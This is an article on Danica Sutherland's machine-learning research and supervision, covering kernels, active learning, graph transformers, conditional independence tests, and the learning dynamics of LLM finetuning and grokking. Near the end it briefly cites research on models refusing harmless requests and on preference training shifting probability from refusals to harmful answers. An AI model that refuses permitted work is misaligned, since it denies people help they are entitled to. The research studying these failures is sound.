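Sutherland taught courses between 2021 and 2025 including Machine Learning and Data Mining, Advanced Machine Learning, two graduate courses in machine learning and one in statistical learning theory, according to her UBC Computer Science staff page, *Danica Sutherland*.

UBC lists five finished theses under her supervision, giving their abstracts but not their authors. Each thesis's author can be identified from the published papers its abstract describes, though less firmly for the thesis on private images.

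| Year | Degree | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Master's | Namrata Deka | Learning features that leave out a sensitive or distracting variable |
| 2023 | Master's | Milad Jalali Asadabadi (probably) | Generating images without exposing private training data |
| 2024 | Master's | Mohamad Amin Mohamadi | Using the eNTK to predict how a network would change, mainly for active learning |
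| 2025 | Doctorate | Wonho Bae | Active learning with few or many labels |
| 2025 | Doctorate | Yi Ren | How training on one example changes predictions on others |

Ren started as a postdoctoral researcher with Yarin Gal at Oxford in 2026, according to his page, *Yi (Joshua) Ren*, on the website of Gal's group, OATML. Mohamadi went to TTIC for a doctorate with Zhiyuan Li.

The thesis on private images describes a new use for the MMD. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a program's output hardly depends on any one person's data. Each use of the private data weakens the guarantee, which is a problem for GANs because their critic uses the real images repeatedly. The thesis instead uses features learned from public images. A program can average these features over the private images once, add random noise to the average, and then train a generator to match it. The generator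 can train for as long as necessary without using the private images again. The method produced usable images for four standard data sets, including CIFAR-10 and a collection of celebrity faces.

### Active learning: which examples should people label?

Labels often cost much more than raw data. A hospital might have a million scans but a radiologist with time to label only 500. In active learning, the model helps choose which scans to label.

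One approach is to label the examples the model is least sure about. This works well once there are many labels. With very few, the model's uncertainty is a poor guide, and the approach often does worse than choosing at random. It is then better to pick typical examples that resemble many others. It is hard to know in advance how few labels is too few for the first approach on a particular problem.

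Bae, Mohamadi and Sutherland began with the case of many labels. An appealing strategy there is to look ahead: imagine that a candidate has been labelled, retrain the network, and see how much its predictions change. But with 10,000 candidates, this means 10,000 rounds of training to choose a single example. In *Making Look-Ahead Active Learning Strategies Feasible with Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022), they replaced the retraining with a formula based on the eNTK. If $L$ is the labelled set with the candidate added, and $y$ its labels, the new prediction on $x$ is approximately

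$$f_{\text{new}}(x) \approx f(x) + K(x, L)\,K(L, L)^{-1}\big(y - f(L)\big).$$

The last bracket contains the network's current errors on the labelled examples, and the kernel determines how correcting them would affect the prediction for $x$. The method beat other look-ahead strategies by large margins and matched or beat the best existing methods of any kind on several benchmarks.

For small budgets, Bae, Noh and Sutherland (2024) proposed MaxHerding. It scores a labelled set $S$ by how well it covers all $N$ available examples:

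$$C(S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{s \in S} k(x_i, s).$$

Each example counts as covered to the extent that it resembles its most similar labelled example. Suppose 90 of 100 photographs are nearly identical, and so are the other 10, but the two groups look nothing alike. Labelling one photograph from the large group gives coverage of about 0.9. Labelling a second from that group adds almost nothing, while labelling one from the small group raises coverage to about 1. MaxHerding repeatedly adds the example that raises coverage most. An earlier method, ProbCover, is the special case in which the kernel is 1 within a fixed distance and 0 beyond it.

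*Uncertainty Herding* (2025), by Bae, Sutherland and Gabriel Oliveira, joins the two approaches by giving each example a weight $u(x_i)$, the model's uncertainty about it:

$$U(S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u(x_i)\,\max_{s \in S} k(x_i, s).$$

When the model's uncertainty is about the same for every example, the weights hardly matter and the method behaves like MaxHerding. When the kernel's bandwidth is tiny, each example covers only itself, so the best choice is the most uncertain one. The method shrinks the bandwidth as the labelled examples get closer together, so it moves from the first behaviour to the second without the user having to decide when. In Bae's experiments it consistently outperformed existing methods over a wide range of budgets. It still depends on features that place similar examples close together, since coverage means little without them.

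Bae's thesis also covers few-shot learning, in which a model learns a new task from a handful of examples, so the choice of examples matters a great deal. A 2025 paper with Bae and others applies active learning to semantic segmentation, where people would otherwise have to label images pixel by pixel.

### Graph transformers: making attention affordable

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds or research papers joined by citations. An ordinary graph neural network passes information along the edges, one step per layer, so it needs many layers to connect distant nodes. A graph transformer avoids this by letting every node attend to every other, which means taking a weighted average of their information with learned weights. But this requires handling every pair of nodes, and one standard benchmark, a citation network called ogbn-arxiv, has about 169,000 papers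 and therefore about 14 billion pairs.

*Exphormer* (2023), by Hamed Shirzad, Ameya Velingker and colleagues, including Sutherland, keeps only a small fraction of these pairs. Each node attends to its neighbours in the original graph, its neighbours in an expander graph that the method adds, and one or more artificial nodes connected to every other node.

An expander graph has few edges but no bottlenecks. Suppose each of $n$ nodes has $d$ neighbours. Let $A$ be the matrix with a 1 for every connected pair and 0 elsewhere, and let $J$ be the matrix of all ones. If $\lambda$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $A$, leaving out the top one, which equals $d$, then

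$$\left\|\tfrac{1}{d}A - \tfrac{1}{n}J\right\| = \frac{\lambda}{d}.$$

The left side compares averaging over a node's neighbours with averaging over the whole graph. In an expander, $\lambda$ is well below $d$, and $k$ rounds of local averaging shrink the difference to $(\lambda/d)^k$. For a large random graph with $d = 6$, $\lambda$ is about 4.5, so ten rounds leave about 6% of the original variation between nodes. This explains how information can cross a huge graph quickly on few edges, but it does not guarantee good predictions, because attention weights are learned and uneven. On the citation network, an expander with six neighbours per node adds about half a million edges. The citations and one artificial node bring the total to fewer than 2 million connections, compared with 14 billion possible pairs.

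Even this can be too many connections, because the original graph may be dense and the network usually ends up ignoring most of them. In *Even Sparser Graph Transformers* (2024), Shirzad, Honghao Lin and colleagues, again including Sutherland, found that narrow and wide networks tend to give weight to the same connections. They therefore first train a narrow network, which takes less computation, on the full set, then train the wide network on only the connections the narrow one uses. This greatly reduces the memory needed for the wide network, but the narrow one still has to process the full set, and the method fails if the two networks would have attended to different connections. A companion workshop paper from the same year covers the theory of when such compression is possible.

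### Conditional independence: ignoring the background

Two variables $X$ and $Z$ are conditionally independent given $Y$ if, once $Y$ is known, $Z$ carries no further information about $X$. Conditional independence is a natural way to state the goal of invariant risk minimization in the example of cows and camels. Let $Y$ be the animal, $Z$ the background and $X$ the features a network extracts from a photograph. Among photographs of cows, the features should carry no information about the background, and likewise for camels. Requiring $X$ to be independent of $Z$ outright would be a mistake, because any feature that identifies cows will be correlated with grass.

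Deka's master's thesis covers two ways of removing unwanted information. MMD-B-Fair, by Deka and Sutherland (2023), reverses the goal of the earlier work on two-sample tests, which chose a kernel to give a test the most power. It trains a network to produce features that still predict the target but give an MMD test as little power as possible to tell sensitive groups apart. Its results were competitive with those of existing methods for fair features.

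The other method, CIRCE, is a penalty that one adds to a network's training objective. Roman Pogodin, Deka and Yazhe Li developed it with Sutherland, Victor Veitch and Gretton, and the ICLR conference ranked their 2023 paper in its top 5%. For any functions $g$ and $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[g(X)\big(h(Z,Y) - \mathbb{E}[h(Z,Y)\mid Y]\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(g(X), h(Z,Y) \mid Y)\big].$$

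The right side is zero for every choice of $g$ and $h$ if and only if $X$ and $Z$ are conditionally independent. Kernels make it possible to check a very rich set of functions at once.

CIRCE needs regression only to estimate the average of $h(Z,Y)$ given $Y$. This average does not involve the network, so a single regression before training is enough. Earlier measures needed new regressions every time the features changed, which was slow and made the estimates inaccurate. CIRCE did better than these measures on several benchmarks, including one on image features.

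A slightly wrong penalty may still improve a network, but a statistical test has to control its false alarms. In 2020, Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved that no test of conditional independence can be both valid for every distribution and useful against any alternative, because dependence can be hidden. If $X$ and $Z$ are dependent given $Y$, one can encode the value of $X$ in the far decimal places of $Y$. Then $Y$ determines $X$, so conditional independence holds, yet the data look practically the same. A test that detects dependence in the original data will therefore raise a false alarm on the altered data.

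Real data rarely contain information hidden in this way, but popular tests still fail on them. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing in Practice* (2025), by Zheng He, Pogodin and colleagues, including Sutherland and Gretton, investigates more ordinary causes of these failures. Its abstract, which Amii (2025) reprints, identifies two, both involving the Kernel-based Conditional Independence test. This test predicts $X$ and $Z$ from $Y$, then checks for dependence between the residuals.

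One cause is error in those predictions. Suppose both are too low by 0.1, and the leftovers otherwise have variance 1. Even under conditional independence, the average product of the leftovers tends to 0.01 instead of 0. With 40,000 samples, its standard error is 0.005, so a simple test at the 5% level would wrongly reject conditional independence about half the time. More test data increase that error rate unless the predictions improve too.

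The other cause is the choice of kernel on $Y$, whose importance earlier work had not recognized. Let $Y$ and $Z$ be independent coin flips, each $+1$ or $-1$, and let $X = YZ$. Then $X$ equals $Z$ when $Y = 1$ and $-Z$ when $Y = -1$. The average of $XZ$ is zero because the two cases cancel, so a test that ignores $Y$ at this stage finds no dependence. The average of $XZY$ is 1, so a test with a suitable kernel on $Y$ can detect the dependence. He and colleagues show that another popular statistic, the Generalized Covariance Measure, is nearly a special case of the kernel test. In its basic form it averages the products directly, so it would miss this dependence. But tuning the kernel to find more dependence also tends to increase false alarms, because the tuned kernel can pick out the places where the predictions are wrong, and the work offers no general solution to these failures.

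He and Sutherland worked on a harder version of the problem in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026). In a sequential test, data arrive over time and the analyst may stop whenever the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary test would raise too many false alarms if applied after every new observation. Testing by betting avoids this by having the analyst start with one unit of imaginary money and bet that the variables are dependent. If they are not, the bets are fair and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, so reaching 20 at any point is evidence of dependence at the 5% level.

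Earlier methods of this kind kept the bets fair by assuming that the analyst knows one variable's conditional distribution exactly. If the analyst has only an estimate, the bets can become slightly favourable, and the money may grow even when there is no dependence to detect. He and Sutherland normalize and recalibrate the bets to correct for this. According to the abstract reprinted by Amii, this greatly reduces the problem while keeping power high, on both synthetic data and real fairness tasks. Shah and Peters' theorem still applies, so the test needs a reasonably good estimate.

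### Queer in AI and name-change policies

Sutherland belongs to Queer in AI, an organization for queer people in the field. Its work includes giving advice and financial support to queer people applying for graduate study. She was one of about 50 named authors of *Queer in AI: A Case Study in Community-Led Participatory AI*, which won a best paper award at the 2023 FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The paper describes how the organization runs its programmes without a strict hierarchy, and where it has fallen short of its own principles. She also co-wrote the organization's 2021 guide to making virtual conferences welcoming to queer participants.

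She is also a member of the Name Change Policy Working Group, which seeks policies that let researchers correct their names on published work. Journals traditionally changed a published article only by issuing a public correction. Under the policies the group supports, the publisher updates the article and its database record on request, without demanding legal documents or publishing a notice of the change. Without such policies, researchers who have changed their names must either leave earlier papers off their CVs or disclose the change to everyone who reads them. In 2021, Sutherland told UBC Computer Science that the group was working on behalf of trans people in this position, and that some members had been doing so for a long time.

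Sutherland lists two talks on the subject, one at a Queer in AI workshop in 2022 and one at the University of Michigan in 2023. The second covered why the policies matter and whether they work. A publisher can correct its own pages, but the old name may remain in copies elsewhere and in the reference lists of other people's papers.

Apart from her praise for Canada's national AI strategy, Sutherland does not appear to have made public statements on AI governance, risk or safety.

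## Research with Yi Ren and Mohamad Amin Mohamadi: how networks change during training

Sutherland's work with Ren and Mohamadi is mostly about how networks change during training, whereas much of learning theory describes them after training has finished. The basic question is how a small training step on one example changes a network's predictions on other examples, which the eNTK measures.

### Learning paths and a cheaper eNTK

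Ren's first paper with Sutherland, *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (Ren, Guo and Sutherland, 2022), deals with wrong labels. Suppose a photograph of a cat in the training data is labelled "dog". A network that trains for long enough will memorize that label. Ren, Guo and Sutherland tracked the predictions for individual training examples and found that the network often moves towards the right answer before turning to the wrong label, which they call a zig-zag path.

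The path results from two competing influences. In each pass through the data, the network takes one step on the mislabelled cat and thousands of steps on other images. Steps on images with a high eNTK score against this one, mostly other cats, pull its prediction towards "cat". Early in training, the network makes large errors on those images, so their combined pull is strong. As the errors shrink, the pull weakens and the prediction moves towards the photograph's own incorrect label.

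To test this, Ren and colleagues changed the labels of 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at random. At the usual early stopping point, the network's top prediction was the original label for about 70% of them. By the end of training it had memorized all the wrong labels. Averaging each image's predictions over training recovered more than 80% of the original labels.

They turned this into a training method, Filter-KD, in which a second network learns from the first one's averaged predictions instead of the labels. On TinyImageNet with 20% of the labels wrong, it reached 40.8% accuracy, compared with 36.6% when the second network learned from an early-stopped first network and 30.5% for ordinary training. With clean labels the three figures were 59.3%, 58.6% and 57.0%, so the method helps mostly when labels are wrong. It stores an averaged prediction for every training example,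 which takes a lot of memory on large data sets. After finishing the work, Ren and his co-authors learned that Sheng Liu and colleagues had studied almost the same problem in a similar way in 2020.

In the preface to the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) writes that Sutherland brought the neural tangent kernel into the framework, which made it "more theoretically solid and interpretable", and that she helped with the theory or checked it on most of their later papers. One of these papers, from 2023, is about reusing a trained network for a new task. The usual procedure is to attach a new final layer, train that layer alone for a while and then train the whole network. The length of the first stage affects how much the rest of the network changes in the second, because a final layer that already predicts well leaves smaller errors to correct.

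For a classifier with $O$ classes and $N$ inputs, the eNTK is a table with $NO$ rows and $NO$ columns, which takes over 1.8 terabytes of memory for CIFAR-10. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, add up the network's $O$ outputs, divide by $\sqrt O$ and compute the kernel of the result. The table shrinks to $N \times N$, which cuts memory by a factor of $O^2$ (100 for CIFAR-10) and computation by up to $O^3$. Other researchers had used similar shortcuts with little justification. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that the relative error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ as the width $n$ of the layers grows. The proof covers only networks with random initial weights, but in experiments on trained networks, the two kernels' predictions grew closer as training went on, and the smaller kernel's were almost always slightly more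 accurate.

### Finetuning: how learning one response affects others

Developers usually finetune a language model in two stages. In supervised finetuning, it learns to reproduce good responses to a set of prompts. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of responses, one of which people preferred. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analysed both stages with a formula for the effect of a single step. Let $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ be the model's probabilities for the possible outputs on input $x$. After a step of size $\eta$ on an example $x'$ with target $y'$,

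$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x) \approx -\eta\, A(x)\, K(x, x')\, G(x', y').$$

$G$, the prediction gap, is the model's current probabilities on $x'$ minus the target, which puts probability 1 on $y'$. $K$ is the eNTK, which determines how much of the correction carries over to $x$. $A$ is a normalization term that subtracts the average change so that the probabilities still sum to 1. For example, in a network that classifies handwritten digits, a training step on a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of 9s, which look similar, but has little effect on images that look very different.

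A response is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the prediction of each token depends on the ones before it. Ren and Sutherland therefore treat the prompt and response together as the input and add up the effects of all the tokens. They assume that one example's relative influence on others stays fairly stable during training, and they checked this in experiments.

They finetuned Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They used 5,000 training examples from each of two public preference data sets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 prompts, they repeatedly measured the log-probability of a dozen kinds of response, including the preferred and rejected ones, ChatGPT's paraphrases of both, answers to other questions and scrambled words.

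During supervised finetuning, paraphrases of the preferred response became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. Scrambled words became less likely throughout. More surprisingly, the model became increasingly likely to answer one training question with the correct answer to a different one. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could cause one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers a question with material it learned for another.

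### The squeezing effect

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ to the same prompt. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before DPO, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. Only the difference between the two terms matters, so the loss can improve while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Several groups had already observed this. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, almost every response they tracked became less likely, including unrelated ones. Since probabilities sum to 1, something else had to be gaining.

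A small example shows what. Suppose a model is choosing between four words. It gives each word a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. A unit step against word $y$ changes the scores by

$$\Delta z_i = p_i \ \text{ for } i \neq y, \qquad \Delta z_y = p_y - 1.$$

Every other word's score rises by that word's current probability, so the most likely of them gains most. The table compares a step that lowers the score of the least likely word, D, with one that lowers the score of the most likely word, A.

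| Word | Probability before | Score change, step against D | Probability after step against D | Probability after step against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

The step against D raises A's probability by 0.08, but D's probability was only 0.01 to begin with. Most of A's gain comes from B and C, which the step did not target. This is called the squeezing effect. Ren and Sutherland proved that, in a softmax classifier with fixed features, the targeted option always falls and the most likely of the others always rises. The remaining options tend to fall, but not always, and the tendency is stronger when the target is unlikely and one option dominates.

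DPO often creates these conditions. Its training pairs usually come from people or other models, so the model being trained may assign both responses a low probability. If the preferred response consists of words like B and C, the squeeze can lower its probability more than the direct push raises it. This also helps explain why DPO tends to work better on responses sampled from the model itself, where the downward push on the rejected response is more like the step against A.

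To find where the missing probability went, Ren and Sutherland looked at the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred response. Over eight passes through the data, the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63. The tokens need not form a good response, and Ren and Sutherland think this may be why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

Their remedy is to include the rejected responses in supervised finetuning too, so that they are no longer unlikely when DPO, which is then run as usual, lowers their probability. They tried this with Qwen1.5-1.8B on Anthropic-HH. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku compared the model's responses to about 1,000 test prompts with those of a model trained the standard way. The table shows how often the new method won.

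| Passes of DPO | Win rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Win rate, Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Before DPO, the extra training on rejected responses makes the model slightly worse, as one would expect. After DPO, the method wins according to both judges, although the 52% win rate from Claude could easily be chance. The comparison covers one small model and one data set, so the evidence for the remedy is weaker than the evidence for the effect.

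The paper won one of three Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR 2025. Ren writes that he and Sutherland formulated the problem together and that she helped with the theory and reorganizing the paper.

### Another explanation for falling probabilities

In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Noam Razin and colleagues instead attribute the fall in the probability of preferred responses to preferred and rejected responses that are too similar. If a model represents the two in nearly the same way, making one less likely also makes the other less likely. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never", for instance, can make "Yes" more likely. The researchers showed that training a model to refuse unsafe requests can similarly move probability from refusals to harmful answers. They also used the model's internal representations to score the similarity of each pair, and prevented the failure by removing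 the pairs with high scores.

The two accounts lead to different remedies, but both can be right. In Ren and Sutherland's formula, similarity acts through $K$ and low probability through $G$. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), about language models that use search tools, includes a theorem that incorrect responses do more damage when the model assigns them low probability and when they resemble correct ones.

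Ren and Sutherland's proof covers only the downward push, and they acknowledge that the upward push can cancel the squeeze. At the first token where two responses differ, the model has seen the same text in both cases. The probability terms in the two pushes therefore cancel, and the remaining step raises the preferred token's score and lowers the rejected one's. The squeeze must come from later tokens, where the preceding text differs. Ren and Sutherland left the full interaction between the two pushes to future work, and Ren's thesis describes the general method as "still developing".

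Other researchers have built on the idea. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeezing effect to directions in which the loss curves sharply, and reduces it with a training method that avoids sharp curvature. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the analysis to models that process images and text, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses it to study why models refuse harmless requests.

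### Negative gradients in reinforcement learning

Sampling responses from the model itself weakens the squeeze, but downward pushes can still cause problems. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training models to reason, has the model write several solutions to the same problem, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025), Wenlong Deng, Ren, Sutherland and colleagues studied the effect of making solutions less likely. They found that training often made correct solutions hardly more likely, or even less likely, which they call lazy likelihood displacement.

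They attribute it to GRPO penalizing every token of an incorrect solution equally. A solution with one arithmetic slip may be correct up to that point, and penalizing the correct steps also makes correct solutions with similar steps less likely. Deng and colleagues use the correct solutions in the group to identify the tokens in such steps and reduce the penalty on them. This consistently improved average scores on mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Ren writes that Deng did most of the work and that he himself helped with the theory.

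The same collaboration continued with *Token Hidden Reward* (2025), which gives each token in correct and incorrect solutions a score for how much training on it raises or lowers the probability of the correct ones. A small share of tokens accounts for most of the effect. Giving more weight to tokens with positive scores made the model's single best answer more accurate. Favouring tokens with negative scores preserved more alternative answers, which raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was right. Developers can therefore choose between the two goals. The method also worked with Llama models and another training algorithm, GSPO.

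### Why networks grok

Mohamadi's other main project with Sutherland was about grokking, in which a network suddenly starts answering new questions correctly long after it has fitted its training data. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 in networks learning modular addition. With a modulus of $p = 47$, the numbers run from 0 to 46 and then start again, so 30 + 25 = 8. The network is trained on some of the sums and must predict the rest. It receives each number only as a symbol, with nothing to indicate that 30 comes just before 31.

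Other researchers had suggested that grokking is a transition from an early kernel regime, in which the eNTK barely changes and the network behaves like a kernel method, to a later rich regime, in which the network learns new features. In *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), Mohamadi, Li and colleagues set out to prove that this transition explains grokking in modular addition. They analysed a two-layer network on two versions of the task. In classification, the network gets $a$ and $b$ and picks the answer $c$. In regression, it gets all three numbers and indicates whether $a + b = c$.

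Their argument about the kernel regime rests on symmetry. The numbers are only symbols, so shuffling them does not change how training proceeds. A kernel method that learned real addition would therefore have to learn every scrambled version of the addition table equally well. But its prediction is a weighted sum of $n$ functions, one for each training example, which the kernel fixes before training. These functions cannot approximate all the scrambled tables unless $n$ is a constant fraction of all possible examples. With fewer examples, the expected squared error is at least half that of always answering 0. Mohamadi and colleagues also proved that a wide enough network's eNTK can fit the regression training data exactly, so early in training one should expect a perfect training score and poor answers on new sums.

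Mohamadi and colleagues proved that, in the rich regime, a regression network performs well on new data if it fits the training data and its largest weight is nearly as small as possible. A classification network does so if it scores the right answer above the others by a large margin relative to the size of its largest weight. They used the largest weight as their measure because Adam, the training algorithm in the original grokking experiments, tends to keep it small. The table shows how much data each regime requires, leaving out logarithmic factors.

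| Task | Possible examples | Kernel regime needs | Rich regime needs | Possible examples, p = 47 | Rich-regime scale, p = 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | $p^3$ | a constant fraction of $p^3$ | about $p^2$ | 103,823 | 2,209 |
| Classification | $p^2$ | a constant fraction of $p^2$ | about $p^{5/3}$ | 2,209 | 612 |

The theorems don't specify the constants, so the last column doesn't give exact thresholds. The regression experiments with $p = 47$ used about 11,600 examples, or 11% of the total.

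In these experiments, Mohamadi and colleagues tracked the eNTK with the approximation from the earlier paper. The eNTK changed by orders of magnitude more after the network had fitted its training data than before. Starting from smaller weights forced the network out of the kernel regime sooner, and shortened or eliminated the delay between fitting the training data and answering new sums correctly. But it slowed training, so the network took longer overall to reach the correct answers. A small transformer, the type of network in which Power and colleagues had discovered grokking, showed the same late change in its eNTK.

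The theory has two gaps. First, Mohamadi and colleagues constructed a network with small weights that solves the task, but they showed only experimentally that training with a slight penalty on the largest weight finds such networks. Second, their lower bound for classification is on squared error. A network can have a large squared error and still rank the right answer first, so the theorem does not rule out accurate answers in the kernel regime.

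Later work supports the importance of feature learning but shows that grokking does not require a neural network. In 2024, Neil Mallinar, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues produced it with a kernel method that repeatedly adjusts its kernel to the data. This does not contradict the theorem, which applies to kernels chosen in advance. The role of regularization is less settled. In 2025, Lucas Prieto and colleagues found that rounding errors in the softmax can prevent networks trained without regularization from grokking, and that these networks do grok once the errors are fixed. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) cites both studies, *Why Do You Grok?*, and a newer theory in which weight decay, a common form of regularization, causes the feature learning.
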